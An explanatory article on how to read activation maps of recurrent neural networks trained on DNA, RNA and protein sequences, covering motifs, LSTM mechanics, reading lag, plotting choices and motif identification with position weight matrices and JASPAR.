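# Reading the hidden-unit activation maps of sequence models trained on DNA, RNA and protein

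## Biological sequences, recurrent networks and the activation map

A recurrent neural network is a computer model that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each element to the next. Since about 2015 researchers have trained such networks on DNA, RNA and protein, and some have plotted the hidden state along the sequence as a heat map, called an activation map. Occasionally a row of the map lines up with a known biological feature, such as a site where a protein binds DNA or a helix in a folded protein. Whether this match is evidence that the network has learned some biology depends on how the network computes its hidden state, what its training rewarded, and how many inferences that claim requires.

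### Sequences, motifs and alignments

DNA is a chain of nucleotides, which biologists write as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. RNA, which cells copy from DNA, has U in place of T. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its alphabet has 20 letters. *DNA sequences alignment in multi-GPUs* gives lengths of hundreds to tens of thousands of letters for RNA and protein sequences, while a DNA sequence can have many millions.

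A motif is a short recurring pattern in a biological sequence, with a known or suspected biological role. Many of the best-studied motifs are binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that attach to DNA and turn genes up or down. These sites are usually 8 to 20 letters long, and the sites of one factor are similar but not identical, as *Transcription-dependent spreading of the Dal80 yeast GATA factor* notes. For example, Polaki, Mattix and Matson (2026), in *GATA2*, describe six proteins of the GATA family that all recognise the core pattern WGATAR, where W stands for A or T and R for A or G. The pattern matches AGATAA, AGATAG, TGATAA and TGATAG. DNA also has two strands, which run in opposite directions and pair A with T and C with G, so a site that reads TGATAA on one strand reads TTATCA on the other. A position weight matrix, which scores every letter at every position, describes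 a motif more finely than this kind of pattern does.

Short patterns often occur by chance. In a random string with the four letters equally common, one of the four GATA words starts at about one position in 1,024, or one in 512 if both strands count. A random genome as long as the human one, about 3.1 billion letters, would contain about six million on both strands. The human genome has about seven million, according to *GATA-dependent transcriptional and epigenetic control of cardiac lineage specification and differentiation*, a review of heart development. Most of these matches could therefore be due to chance.

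An alignment is an arrangement of two or more sequences in rows, with gaps where needed, so that corresponding letters share a column. For two short invented strings it might look like this:

```
ACTGATAAG
AC-GATTAG
```

Seven columns match, one holds a mismatch (A over T) and one holds a gap. An alignment program gives each kind of column a value and looks for the alignment with the highest total. With +1 for a match, −1 for a mismatch and −2 for a gap, this one scores 4. When the two sequences are related, *A deep learning–based score to evaluate multiple sequence alignments* defines two letters in one column as hypothetical descendants of a single ancestral letter. Biologists also align molecules that bind to each other. A microRNA is a short RNA that reduces the output of a gene by pairing with the gene's messenger RNA. In an alignment of the two, a good column holds letters that pair,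 such as A with U, and does not imply common descent.

### How a recurrent network reads a sequence

A network computes with numbers, so the letters of a sequence must first be converted. *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes one-hot encoding as the most common method for DNA and RNA. This method turns each letter into a row of zeros with a single 1, so A becomes [1, 0, 0, 0] and C becomes [0, 1, 0, 0]. For protein, the row has 20 entries.

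The plain recurrent network then applies one formula at every position *t*:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the one-hot vector for the current letter, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous letter, and hₜ is the new hidden state. Each entry of hₜ is a hidden unit. The matrix W weights the current letter, the matrix U weights the previous state, and the vector b shifts the sum. The function tanh then squeezes every entry between −1 and 1. The network starts from a state of zeros. It uses the same W, U and b at every position, so it can take a sequence of any length. Training sets the numbers in W, U and b.

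Suppose a network has a single unit with a weight of 2 for G and 0 for the other letters, a weight of 0.5 on its own previous value, and no shift. On the string GAT its values are 0.96, 0.45 and 0.22. On CAT they are 0, 0 and 0. The unit's values on A and T differ between the two strings because part of its response to G carries over to later positions. The value at a position therefore depends on that letter and everything before it, and a response can appear after the letters that caused it.

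The hidden state stays the same size however long the sequence is, so it can only be a lossy summary of the past. B2SLab's *Time-Series & Sequence Modeling with RNNs* (2026), a set of lecture slides for bioinformatics students, puts the useful memory of a plain recurrent network at 10 to 20 steps. During training, the error signal passes through one multiplication per position on its way back to an early letter. Over a long stretch it usually shrinks to almost nothing, so the network learns local patterns and misses distant ones.

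Gated networks deal with this. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a second vector, the cell state, beside the hidden state. At each letter, it uses the letter and the previous hidden state to compute three gates, which are sets of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of each old cell value is kept, the input gate sets how much new content enters, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. If a forget gate stays near 1 and its input gate near 0, the cell value stays almost unchanged, and B2SLab puts the reach at 100 steps or more. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is similar but uses one vector and two gates. Its update gate blends the old state with a proposed new one, and its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the proposal. A GRU has three quarters as many parameters as an LSTM of the same size.

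Anyone plotting an LSTM therefore has to choose between the hidden state and the cell state. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) found cell states easier to work with in *LSTMVis*, a visualisation tool for recurrent networks, though their paper calls both "hidden states". The two are not interchangeable, because a cell value can be well outside −1 to 1 and the output gate can hide it from the rest of the network.

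Many genomic models also run two LSTMs over the same sequence, one from each end, and join their outputs. Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016) did this in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, reasoning that genomic sequence has no innate direction. The model then has context from both sides of a position, but it still doesn't read the opposite strand. For example, TGATAA read backwards is AATAGT, while the opposite strand reads TTATCA.

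### What training rewards

Two recurrent networks with the same equations can end up with very different hidden states, depending on what they had to predict.

Classifiers learn from labelled sequences. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a separate one on each of 108 binding datasets, most of them to predict whether a particular transcription factor, such as GATA1, binds a given 101-letter sequence. The positive examples came from places in the genome where ChIP-seq, a laboratory method, had found the protein. The negative examples were shuffled versions of the positives that kept the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs. Their recurrent model averages each unit's activation over all positions and turns the averages into one probability. Training does not push such a network to encode anything that doesn't help predict the yes-or-no label. Other classifiers label every position, for instance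 marking each amino acid in a protein as helix or sheet.

A next-letter model is trained without labels. At each position in a sequence, it assigns a probability to every possible next letter, and training raises the probability of the letter that actually follows. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs this way on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel, and found single cells that tracked structure no one had labeled. One cell's activation was high at the start of each line and fell steadily until the line break. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back over only 100 characters.

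This difference affects how much a match with biology tells us. If a classifier trained on GATA1 binding develops a unit that rises at GATA sites, training on the labels encourages this. The same unit in a next-letter model is more surprising, because its training data did not mark the sites. However, an A may be a good guess after the letters TGAT, and a unit that helps to make that guess will be active there whether or not the network represents the whole site as a single feature.

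Recurrent models were used in this field mainly from about 2015 to 2019, alongside other architectures. Lanchantin and colleagues compared them with convolutional networks, which slide short pattern detectors along the sequence. They scored each model by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best purely recurrent model averaged 0.876, the best convolutional one 0.902, and a model that fed convolutional detectors into an LSTM 0.925. Two years later, Ching, Himmelstein and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* that LSTMs might yet become more widely used on biological sequences.

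Transformers overtook recurrent networks. A Transformer compares every position directly with every other, so information about a distant letter does not have to pass through a long chain of updates. Protein language models now use this design. For sequences of more than about 1,000 positions, B2SLab recommends Transformers or structured state-space models, a newer family that carries a state forward as recurrent networks do. It still rates the LSTM a strong baseline where data are scarce. Researchers who look inside the newer models tend to rely less on single units than on sparse autoencoders, which represent the activations as a small number of active features.

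### The activation map

Saving a trained network's hidden state after each letter of a sequence gives a table of *D* rows, one per hidden unit, and *T* columns, one per letter. An activation map is this table with the numbers shown as colours. Some authors swap the rows and columns. The table below shows invented values for three units and the eight letters CTGATAAC.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
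|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | C | T | G | A | T | A | A | C |
| Unit 1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Unit 2 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Unit 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The word TGATAA, a GATA site, occupies positions 2 to 7. Unit 1 rises through the site, peaks at its end and then drops. Unit 2 is high on every A and low elsewhere. Unit 3 rises slowly whatever the letter. In a heat map with one row per unit, the order of the rows is arbitrary because it doesn't affect the computation. Most people would call the first row the GATA unit, but real maps rarely have a row this clear. Strobelt and colleagues found that in text and biological data single units with a readable meaning were rare, apart from a few that followed quotes, brackets and commas.

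### From an active unit to a claim about biology

Getting from the first row of that table to a discovery involves five claims: the unit is active here, its activity matches a known element, the unit represents that element, the network uses it, and biology works that way. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people easily move from one to the next without it, often within a single sentence.

Whether a unit counts as active depends on its activation values and on the cutoff chosen. In LSTMVis, the user sets a threshold, and a unit is "on" wherever its activation reaches that threshold. Unit 1 is on at positions 5 to 7 with a threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold to 0.3 extends this to positions 4 to 8, which include a letter outside the site.

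Establishing that a unit matches an element requires many sequences, with and without the element, and an estimate of how often matches would occur by chance. About one in six random 101-letter sequences contains a GATA word on one strand or the other, so in a large collection of maps some active stretches will coincide with one by chance. Five of the six letters in TGATAA are also A or T, so a unit that kept a running count of A and T would produce nearly the same row as Unit 1.

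Researchers disagree about what an internal state must do to count as representing something. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, separate four properties of such a state: it can carry information, the information can be useful for the system's goals, the information can be in a format that later stages can read, and the system can actually use it. On the loosest view they describe, carrying information is enough, so every hidden unit represents its input. But this view doesn't determine what the unit represents. Their example is a type of cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one, and could equally be said to represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. Similarly, unit 1 could be said to represent GATA sites or AT-rich stretches. Calling it a GATA unit requires testing it on sequences that have one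 feature without the other, such as AT-rich DNA with no GATA site.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) gives a stricter definition of representation: the state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, and exploiting it must enable robust behaviour. This makes use part of the definition, but it seems better to keep representation and use separate when reading activation maps, because different experiments provide evidence about each.

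Activation maps alone cannot show whether the network uses a unit, because that is a causal question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such questions into three levels introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. These are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?), and evidence at one level is not enough to support a claim at the level above. In their example, a language model's activations predict when it will refuse a request. Refusal can then be decoded from the activations, but Joshi and colleagues do not accept this as evidence that the model represents refusal there. An earlier layer might encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusals. Similarly, in the GATA case, the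 AT-richness of the sequence could increase Unit 1's activation and affect the network's output by another route. Testing whether the network uses Unit 1 requires changing the unit, for example by setting it to zero, and checking whether the prediction changes. A positive result applies only to the particular change made and the sequences tested, and other units may have the same function.

Even if a network demonstrably relies on GATA sites, the patterns it has learned may hold in its training data but not in cells. Lanchantin and colleagues trained their classifiers to tell real genomic DNA from shuffled DNA, so any regularity that the shuffling destroyed could help them, whether or not it affects protein binding. The motif is also a weak guide to where a protein binds. Of the seven million GATA matches in the human genome, only a small subset is occupied in heart tissue. The same difficulty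 arises in Polaki and colleagues' work on the lining of the uterus, where GATA6 may replace GATA2 in endometriosis. Both proteins recognise WGATAR, but their sequence preferences within and around it differ, so the shared motif does not establish that GATA6 can bind where GATA2 did. Establishing that would require a genome-wide record of GATA6 binding in those cells, and none exists.

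## How an activation map is drawn, and what the drawing hides

To draw an activation map, a researcher runs a sequence through a trained network, saves the hidden units' activations after each letter, rescales them, orders the units and turns each value into a colour. Each step involves a choice, so two people can draw maps from the same network and sequence that seem to show different things. Even with a careful map, a reader can pick out the wrong letters, because a recurrent network usually responds to a motif only after reading it.

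### Origins in text models

The practice comes from networks that predict the next character of a text. In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Hermans and Schrauwen trained such networks on a Wikipedia corpus of about 1.4 billion characters. One network had five recurrent layers, each taking the hidden state of the layer below as input and also feeding the output directly. For a passage with a 296-character phrase in brackets, they plotted how much each layer of this network added to the score for a closing bracket. The top layer's contribution rose strongly when the bracket opened, stayed high for the whole phrase and dropped as soon as the bracket closed, although the training sequences were only 250 characters long. A full stop inside the brackets usually ended the effect, and the network could not handle nested brackets.

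This plot has one line per layer, and each line is a weighted sum over about 700 units, so it doesn't show whether any single unit followed the bracket. In *Sequential Interpretability*, a review of methods for explaining sequence models, Shickel and Rashidi (2020) credit Hermans and Schrauwen with lining up cell activations with text, but that description fits Karpathy and colleagues better. Karpathy and colleagues printed the text and coloured each character by the value of one LSTM cell at that point, from red for −1 to blue for +1. Each coloured passage is in effect one row of an activation map. They showed the line-length and quotation cells this way.

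Karpathy and colleagues showed selected cells and did not count how many were interpretable. The commonly cited figure comes from a May 2015 blog post in which Karpathy estimated, without giving a criterion, that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable. That would be about 77 of the 1,536 cells in the largest network size in the paper, which had three layers of 512 cells. Karpathy also called many of the post's conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state spreads information over many units.

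### Running the sequence

A recurrent network starts from a state of zeros, so the first columns of a map come from a network that has processed almost no context. This affects genomes more than short sequences because genomes are too long to process in one go, so programs cut them into windows. Working slides from GenomeNet, a research project on neural networks for genomes, illustrate the problem with the repeating sequence 000100010001. A network given only the characters 00 cannot determine whether a 0 or a 1 comes next, since both occur. A "stateful" network has the information to do so because it carries over its hidden state from the previous window. The two networks reach different hidden states on the same characters, so their maps would differ in those columns. A researcher can reduce the problem by starting the run well before the region of interest and discarding the early columns.

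When a network has several layers, the researcher also has to choose which one to draw. Hermans and Schrauwen tested how long a change in the input affects each layer's state by running networks on two copies of a text that differed by one mistyped character. They measured the distance between the two hidden states at each later character and averaged it over 50,000 cases. In the network where every layer fed the output, the typo's effect faded quickly in the three lower layers, but a trace of it lasted much longer in the upper two. In the network where only the top layer fed the output, the effect lasted very long in all of the top three layers. The layers of untrained networks differed far less in how long the effect lasted. The typical length of a dark band in a map can therefore depend on the layer and on how that layer connects to the output.

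### Reading lag and memory carry-over

Suppose a four-letter motif occupies positions 21 to 24 of a DNA sequence and one unit detects it. The unit stays at 0 until the network reads the motif's last letter, jumps to 1, and then falls to 0.9 of its previous value at each further letter. The table also gives the change in the unit's value from one letter to the next.

| Position | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
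|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the motif | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

The unit is above half its peak from position 24 to position 30, which appears on the map as a dark band seven letters wide. A researcher who cuts out the letters under the band gets the last letter of the motif and six letters that had no part in triggering the unit. Repeating this for a thousand sequences wouldn't recover the motif, because the collected letters would show one constant position followed by six that look like ordinary DNA.

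The band starts late because the unit switches on only after the network has read enough of the sequence to recognize the feature. One neuron in Karpathy's blog post responds to Wikipedia links, which begin with two opening square brackets, and it stays off until the second bracket. The delay can be shorter than a whole motif if the first few letters make the rest likely, and longer if the network needs more context to confirm a match.

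The band has a long tail because the unit carries over part of its value from one letter to the next. If a unit keeps a fraction *r* of its value at each letter, it stays above half its peak for about ln 0.5 / ln *r* letters after the peak. That is about 3 letters when *r* is 0.8, between 6 and 7 when it is 0.9, and about 69 when it is 0.99. In an LSTM, the forget gate plays the role of *r* while no new content enters the cell. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was above 0.9 or below 0.1 on text. Several cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time, so they could hold a value over very long stretches. No cell had a forget gate that stayed below 0.1, which would have made it respond only to the current input. Gates in the first layer mostly took intermediate values. If networks trained on DNA behave similarly, one map will contain both short and very long bands, and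 a band's width will be a poor guide to the width of the element that caused it.

The left edge of the band is a better guide to the cause. It marks the letter at which the network had read enough to activate the unit, so in a network that reads from left to right, the cause must lie at or before that letter. In the example, the eight letters ending at position 24 contain the whole motif.

Plotting changes instead of values makes the edge easier to see. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) defined a network's response to an input as the hidden state after it minus the hidden state before it. In the example this gives one large value at position 24 and small negative values afterwards, so the band shrinks to a single column. That column is still at the last letter of the motif, so the reading lag remains. The same input can also cause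 different changes depending on what came before it, so Ming and colleagues averaged the response to each word over many contexts. This is informative for English, which has thousands of words, but for DNA it would leave four numbers per unit, one per letter, which cannot describe a motif. The responses would have to be averaged for each short string of letters instead.

### Hidden state or cell state

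The two vectors of an LSTM give different pictures of the same event. The hidden value is the output gate multiplied by tanh of the cell value:

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

If the values in the table are cell values and the output gate is fully open, the hidden value peaks at 0.76 and stays above half its peak through position 32, two letters longer than the cell value. The difference is greater for larger cell values, because tanh flattens large numbers. If the cell value jumps to 3 and decays at the same rate, it still falls below half its peak after position 30, but the hidden value stays above half its own through position 40.

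The output gate can move the band. If the gate is closed from position 24 to 34 and opens at 35, the hidden row is blank over the motif and turns dark 11 letters after it. Karpathy and colleagues found no cell whose output gate was always open or always closed, so the cell-state and hidden-state maps will differ somewhere for most cells. A cell-state map shows what the layer is storing, and a hidden-state map shows what it passes on at each letter. The paper coloured text by tanh of the cell value, while the blog post coloured it by the hidden state. A GRU has only one state vector, so it doesn't require this choice.

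### Two reading directions

A network that reads from right to left reaches the motif at position 24 and finishes reading it at position 21. If one of its units detects the motif and decays at the same rate as before, the unit's activation is above half its peak from position 21 to position 15. The dark band now lies to the left of the motif and again overlaps it at one position.

Bidirectional networks contain both forward and backward units. *Architecture of the best DeepGQ model* describes a genomic network with two LSTM layers and 250 units per direction, which passes 500 numbers per position to the next layer. In a map of all 500 rows, some bands trail off to the right of their cause and others to the left, and readers can't tell which are which unless the researcher labels the rows. Adding a forward row to a backward row makes the map even harder to read. In the example, the sum is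 1 at positions 21 and 24 but 0 at positions 22 and 23, so the map shows two dark bands with a pale gap in the middle of the motif.

The rule that a forward unit's band begins at or after its cause holds only in the first layer, or in a network that reads in one direction throughout. Each unit in the second layer of a standard bidirectional LSTM receives the first layer's states from both directions, so a second-layer forward unit at position 10 can already have information about a motif at position 21, which reached it through the first layer's backward units.

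A backward network's map can also be drawn in reverse by mistake. The network reads from the last letter to the first, and some programs save its states in that order. If the researcher forgets to reverse them, a band that belongs at positions 15 to 21 of a 101-letter sequence appears at positions 81 to 87. Running a sequence with a known motif planted off-centre reveals the error.

### Scaling, colour and order

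A second unit in the same map might be unrelated to the motif and drift between 0.02 and 0.05. If the whole map uses one colour scale, this unit's row is almost blank. If the program stretches each row to fill the colour range, the unit's highest value is as dark as the motif unit's peak, and its drift looks like a strong pattern. A shared scale can hide a real pattern when another unit has much larger values. For example, an LSTM cell that counts letters can reach 20, and on a scale from 0 to 20 a motif unit that peaks at 1 barely shows. A reader therefore needs to know which scale the map uses. Neither scale shows how important a unit is, because the network multiplies each hidden value by a weight before using it, and a small value can have a large weight.

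The sign of a unit's activations is also arbitrary in a plain tanh network. Changing the signs of the unit's bias and of all the weights into and out of it flips the sign of its activations but leaves every prediction unchanged. A unit that drops to −1 at a motif therefore detects it as well as one that rises to 1. On a scale from white for the lowest value to black for the highest, the drop looks like a gap and the rise like a band, and most people look for bands. A scale with white at zero and a different colour on each side makes both equally visible.

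Colour also blurs the ends of a band, because on a continuous colour scale each reader sets the cutoff by eye. Strobelt and colleagues tried a heat map in an early prototype of LSTMVis but dropped it, partly because readers judge position much better than colour. They also objected that a heat map becomes unwieldy with many units and draws attention to neighbouring rows, although the network makes no use of their order.

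Many researchers order the rows by clustering, which places units with similar activations next to each other. The map then shows clear blocks, but clustering also produces blocks from random numbers, so they alone are not evidence that the network's units are organised into groups. The grouping also depends on the scaling. Two units that respond at the same positions, one peaking at 1 and the other at 0.1, usually fall into the same cluster if the program rescales each row first, and into different clusters if it doesn't. A reasonable test is to cluster the units on one half of the sequences and check whether the groups persist on the other half.

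Some tools do not draw one row per unit. *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states in recurrent neural networks* describes a main view that projects all the hidden states for all input sequences into one picture. This shows which states are similar, but not the activation of each unit.

### One sequence or an average

A map of one sequence may show a pattern peculiar to that sequence. Averaging over many sequences removes such patterns, but the researcher first has to line the sequences up at a landmark, such as the centre of a binding region from a ChIP-seq experiment or the start of a gene. The result depends on how precisely the landmark locates the motif. Suppose the unit in the table reaches 1 in every one of a thousand sequences, but the motifs end at points spread evenly over 20 positions around the landmark. The average then never rises above 0.44. A reader could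 easily mistake the unit for a weak detector, although it responded fully to every motif. If instead only a quarter of the sequences contain the motif and all of them line up perfectly, the average peaks at 0.25. The average alone doesn't distinguish a unit that responds weakly everywhere from one that responds strongly in a few sequences.

Averages can also make a unit look more specific than it is. The DNA around many landmarks has an unusual mix of letters, and any unit that responds to this mix will show a smooth band there, even without a motif. Checking for this requires a second average over sequences with the same letter mix but no landmark. For proteins and other sequences of different lengths, aligning at the first letter gives a different picture from aligning at the last, because the alignment changes how much of each sequence the network has read by a given column.

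### LSTMVis and RNNVis

In LSTMVis, Strobelt and colleagues used a line plot instead of a heat map. Each line is one unit, and its height at a position is the unit's activation there. The user selects a stretch of text and a threshold, and the program finds the units that stay at or above the threshold throughout the stretch. The user can also require that these units be below the threshold immediately before or after the stretch. The program then searches a large dataset for other stretches where many of the same units reach the threshold. It lists the 50 best matches and can show annotations, such as parts of speech, beside them.

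Strobelt and colleagues first tested their tool on an artificial language of nested brackets, with digits that gave the nesting depth. Most of the activity changed at the brackets, and selecting a stretch at depth four brought up other stretches at depth four. In a model trained on newspaper text, selecting a noun phrase returned almost only noun phrases. The program could not confirm that the model separated phrase types, so they recorded which units were on for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated dataset and, outside the tool, projected these patterns onto a plane, where the two types formed separate groups. Single units were easiest to interpret in a model trained on about 219,000 chords from pop and rock songs, which are very repetitive. Some units switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and off when it resolved.

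This way of searching works well for units that stay on for as long as something lasts, like a bracket or a chord progression, but poorly for motif detectors. If a user selects the motif at positions 21 to 24, the search misses the unit in the table because it is off at the first three letters. To find it, the user would have to select a stretch that begins at the motif's last letter. The threshold also misses any unit that marks the motif by falling to −1.

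Strobelt and colleagues worked with a researcher who had trained a mixed convolutional and recurrent network on 2.3 billion base pairs of DNA to predict binding sites. To meet the researcher's needs, they added to their tool a zoom function for long stretches of single letters, axes that adjust to the range of each layer, and support for any number of annotation tracks, which let a user compare predicted sites with true ones. The published example shows a stretch of genome with seven tracks of predicted binding sites. The researcher used the tool mainly for debugging, and found that one layer used very few of its available states and that a badly aligned convolutional layer had produced artefacts in another. These findings helped with the design of later experiments. Strobelt and colleagues report no unit in the network that followed a binding site.

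Ming and colleagues built RNNVis because they thought that line plots would not work for hundreds or thousands of units. In the text models they studied, each word changed almost every unit and each unit responded to many words. RNNVis lets a user look up the words that move a single unit most on average. It also uses these average responses to group units and words simultaneously, and places each group of units beside the words that move it most. It draws the units as cells of a memory chip and the words as a word cloud. A group can have a clear meaning even when none of its units does. However, the order and grouping of the units now come from an algorithm, and are as sensitive to its settings as those in a clustered heat map.

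### Bacterial genomes in deepG

deepG (2019), a software package for training LSTMs on genomes, applies this approach to bacteria. It was designed to work with the text tools: it includes the same artificial bracket language that Strobelt and colleagues used, and one of its functions writes a file for LSTMVis. Its introductory example trains a network with two layers of 25 cells on about 5,000 letters of the *E. coli* genome, in windows of 250, and then saves the network's states along the same letters. This demonstrates the software and isn't a biological result. The network has about 8,000 adjustable weights, more than the number of letters it learns from, so a pattern in its map could come from memorised sequence. deepG's *visualizePrediction*, an interactive viewer for hidden states, opens on cell 1 of layer 1 and positions 0 to 800. Since the numbering of cells is arbitrary, the first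 picture a user sees is of a random unit.

The GenomeNet slides describe a more systematic search. A script takes genomes with annotated features, such as coding sequences, repeats and ribosomal RNA genes, and fits a logistic regression that predicts from the neurons' activations whether a position lies inside a feature. An L1 penalty pushes most of the regression weights to zero, and the script ranks the remaining neurons. When several neurons carry the same information, the regression often keeps one and drops the others, so a neuron missing from the list may still follow the feature. The slides also show the activations of randomly chosen neurons for comparison, which is better than showing the top neurons alone. But the best of many neurons will beat a random one even when the annotation is meaningless. Repeating the whole ranking with the features moved to random places in the genome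 would show how well the best neuron does by chance.

The language models behind these plots had learned only part of what a genome contains. According to the slides, earlier versions predicted the next letter correctly about 37% of the time, against 25% for random guessing among four letters. The project has since moved away from hidden-state maps. GenomeNet's *R toolbox for deep neural networks optimized for genomic datasets*, the newer page for deepG, lists integrated gradients as its interpretation method. This method assigns each input letter a share of the model's prediction. The *Supplementary Methods* for a later deepG study describe a bidirectional LSTM for telling human from bacterial DNA. The models that find CRISPR arrays and ribosomal RNA genes and predict whether a bacterium forms spores are convolutional networks, which carry no hidden state from letter to letter.

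## From an active stretch of sequence to a named motif

An activation map or a filter can pick out a stretch of letters but does not identify it as a known motif. To identify it, researchers usually collect the stretches that activate one part of the network most strongly, summarise them in a table of letter frequencies and search a database of known motifs for a similar table. This procedure developed around convolutional filters. A filter, also called a kernel, is a small table of weights, with one weight for each letter at each position. The network slides the filter along the sequence and at each place adds up the weights of the letters beneath it. The sum is the filter's activation there, and most networks replace negative sums with zero.

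### Collecting and stacking the windows

Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, used a typical procedure. They ran each first-layer filter over every test sequence and found the position where its activation was highest. They dropped any sequence whose highest activation was below 70% of the filter's maximum possible activation. From each remaining sequence, they cut out the letters under the filter at that position. The filter's first column sits over the first letter of every window, so the windows are already aligned, and the researcher can stack them and count the letters in each column.

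Other groups use looser rules. In *DeepHistone*, a model that predicts chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, a stretch counts as active if it reaches 90% of the highest activation in its own sequence, so even a sequence without the motif contributes its closest match. *Enhancing the interpretability of transcription factor binding site prediction using attention mechanism* describes a rule that takes the window with the highest activation from each sequence, provided that activation is above zero. A loose cutoff adds poor matches that make the counts more even, while a strict one makes the motif look less variable than it is by keeping only close copies of the string that activates the filter most.

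Onimaru, Nishimura and Kuraku (2020), in *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network*, skipped the windows and turned the filter weights directly into letter probabilities. They found matches to the motifs of well-known factors such as CTCF and SOX9. Using the weights avoids the cutoff, but they show which letters the filter would respond to, whether or not the genome contains them in that combination.

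These methods produce some pattern for any filter, even one with random weights, because the researcher selects windows for how well they fit the filter. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that the filter learned it in training.

### From counts to a position weight matrix

In a made-up example, a filter six letters wide yields eight windows: AGATAA three times, TGATAA twice, and AGATAG, TGATAG and AGATTA once each. In the first column, A appears five times and T three times, so their frequencies are 5/8 = 0.625 and 3/8 = 0.375.

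A position weight matrix compares these frequencies with the background, meaning how common each letter is in general. Its entry for letter *a* at position *i* is a log-odds score:

sᵢ(a) = log₂ ( pᵢ(a) / b(a) )

Here pᵢ(a) is the frequency of letter a in column i, and b(a) is its background frequency, which is 0.25 if all four letters are equally common. A letter that never appears in a column would score minus infinity, so programs first add a small pseudocount to the counts. The table below uses a pseudocount of 0.25 for every letter, so the adjusted counts in each column sum to nine. Original counts are in brackets.

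| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.22 (5) | −3.17 (0) | 1.87 (8) | −3.17 (0) | 1.69 (7) | 1.47 (6) |
| C | −3.17 (0) | −3.17 (0) | −3.17 (0) | −3.17 (0) | −3.17 (0) | −3.17 (0) |
| G | −3.17 (0) | 1.87 (8) | −3.17 (0) | −3.17 (0) | −3.17 (0) | 0.00 (2) |
| T | 0.53 (3) | −3.17 (0) | −3.17 (0) | 1.87 (8) | −0.85 (1) | −3.17 (0) |
| Information (bits) | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.46 | 1.19 |

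A string's score is the sum of the entries for its letters, one from each column. AGATAA scores about 10, so it is about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, times as likely under the motif as under the background. AGATCA scores only 5.1 because its fifth letter is C. A filter's activation is a sum of the same form, which is why Koo and Eddy describe a filter as something like a position weight matrix.

The last row measures how strongly each column constrains the letter. Koo and Eddy use the standard formula for information content:

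Iᵢ = log₂ 4 + Σₐ pᵢ(a) log₂ pᵢ(a)

A column's information content is 2 bits when the column always holds the same letter and 0 when all four are equally common. A sequence logo, the usual picture of a motif, draws each column as a stack of letters whose total height is its information content. The row uses the raw frequencies, without the pseudocount, and adds up to 9.7 bits. As a rule of thumb, a motif with *I* bits turns up by chance about once in 2ᴵ positions. The pattern WGATAR has exactly 10 bits, which gives the rate of one in 1,024 positions on one strand.

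The formula assumes equal letter frequencies. If A and T each make up 30% of the genome, a column that always holds A carries 1.74 bits and one that always holds G carries 2.32, so a GATA motif stands out less than its logo suggests. Using too few windows also inflates the information content. Eight windows of random letters would show about 0.3 bits per column by chance, and a single window shows 2 bits in every column, whatever it contains.

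### Searching JASPAR with Tomtom

JASPAR is an open database of the binding preferences of transcription factors, each stored as a table of letter frequencies. Its main collection now holds 2,633 profiles, 1,019 of them from vertebrates (Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues, 2025, *JASPAR 2026*). Curators add a profile to this collection only if independent evidence in the literature supports it. A separate collection holds 1,231 good-quality profiles without such support. *ATtRACT* is a similar database for proteins that bind RNA.

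*Quantifying similarity between motifs* (Gupta et al., 2007) introduced Tomtom, the program most of these studies use to search JASPAR. Tomtom slides the new matrix, the query, along each matrix in the database and tries both strands. At each offset it compares the overlapping columns, by default using the Euclidean distance between their letter frequencies, and adds up the results. The total depends on how many columns overlap, so Tomtom converts it into a p-value, the probability of a total at least as good by chance. It calculates this probability by comparing the query's columns with every column in the database and treating a random motif as a series of draws from those columns.

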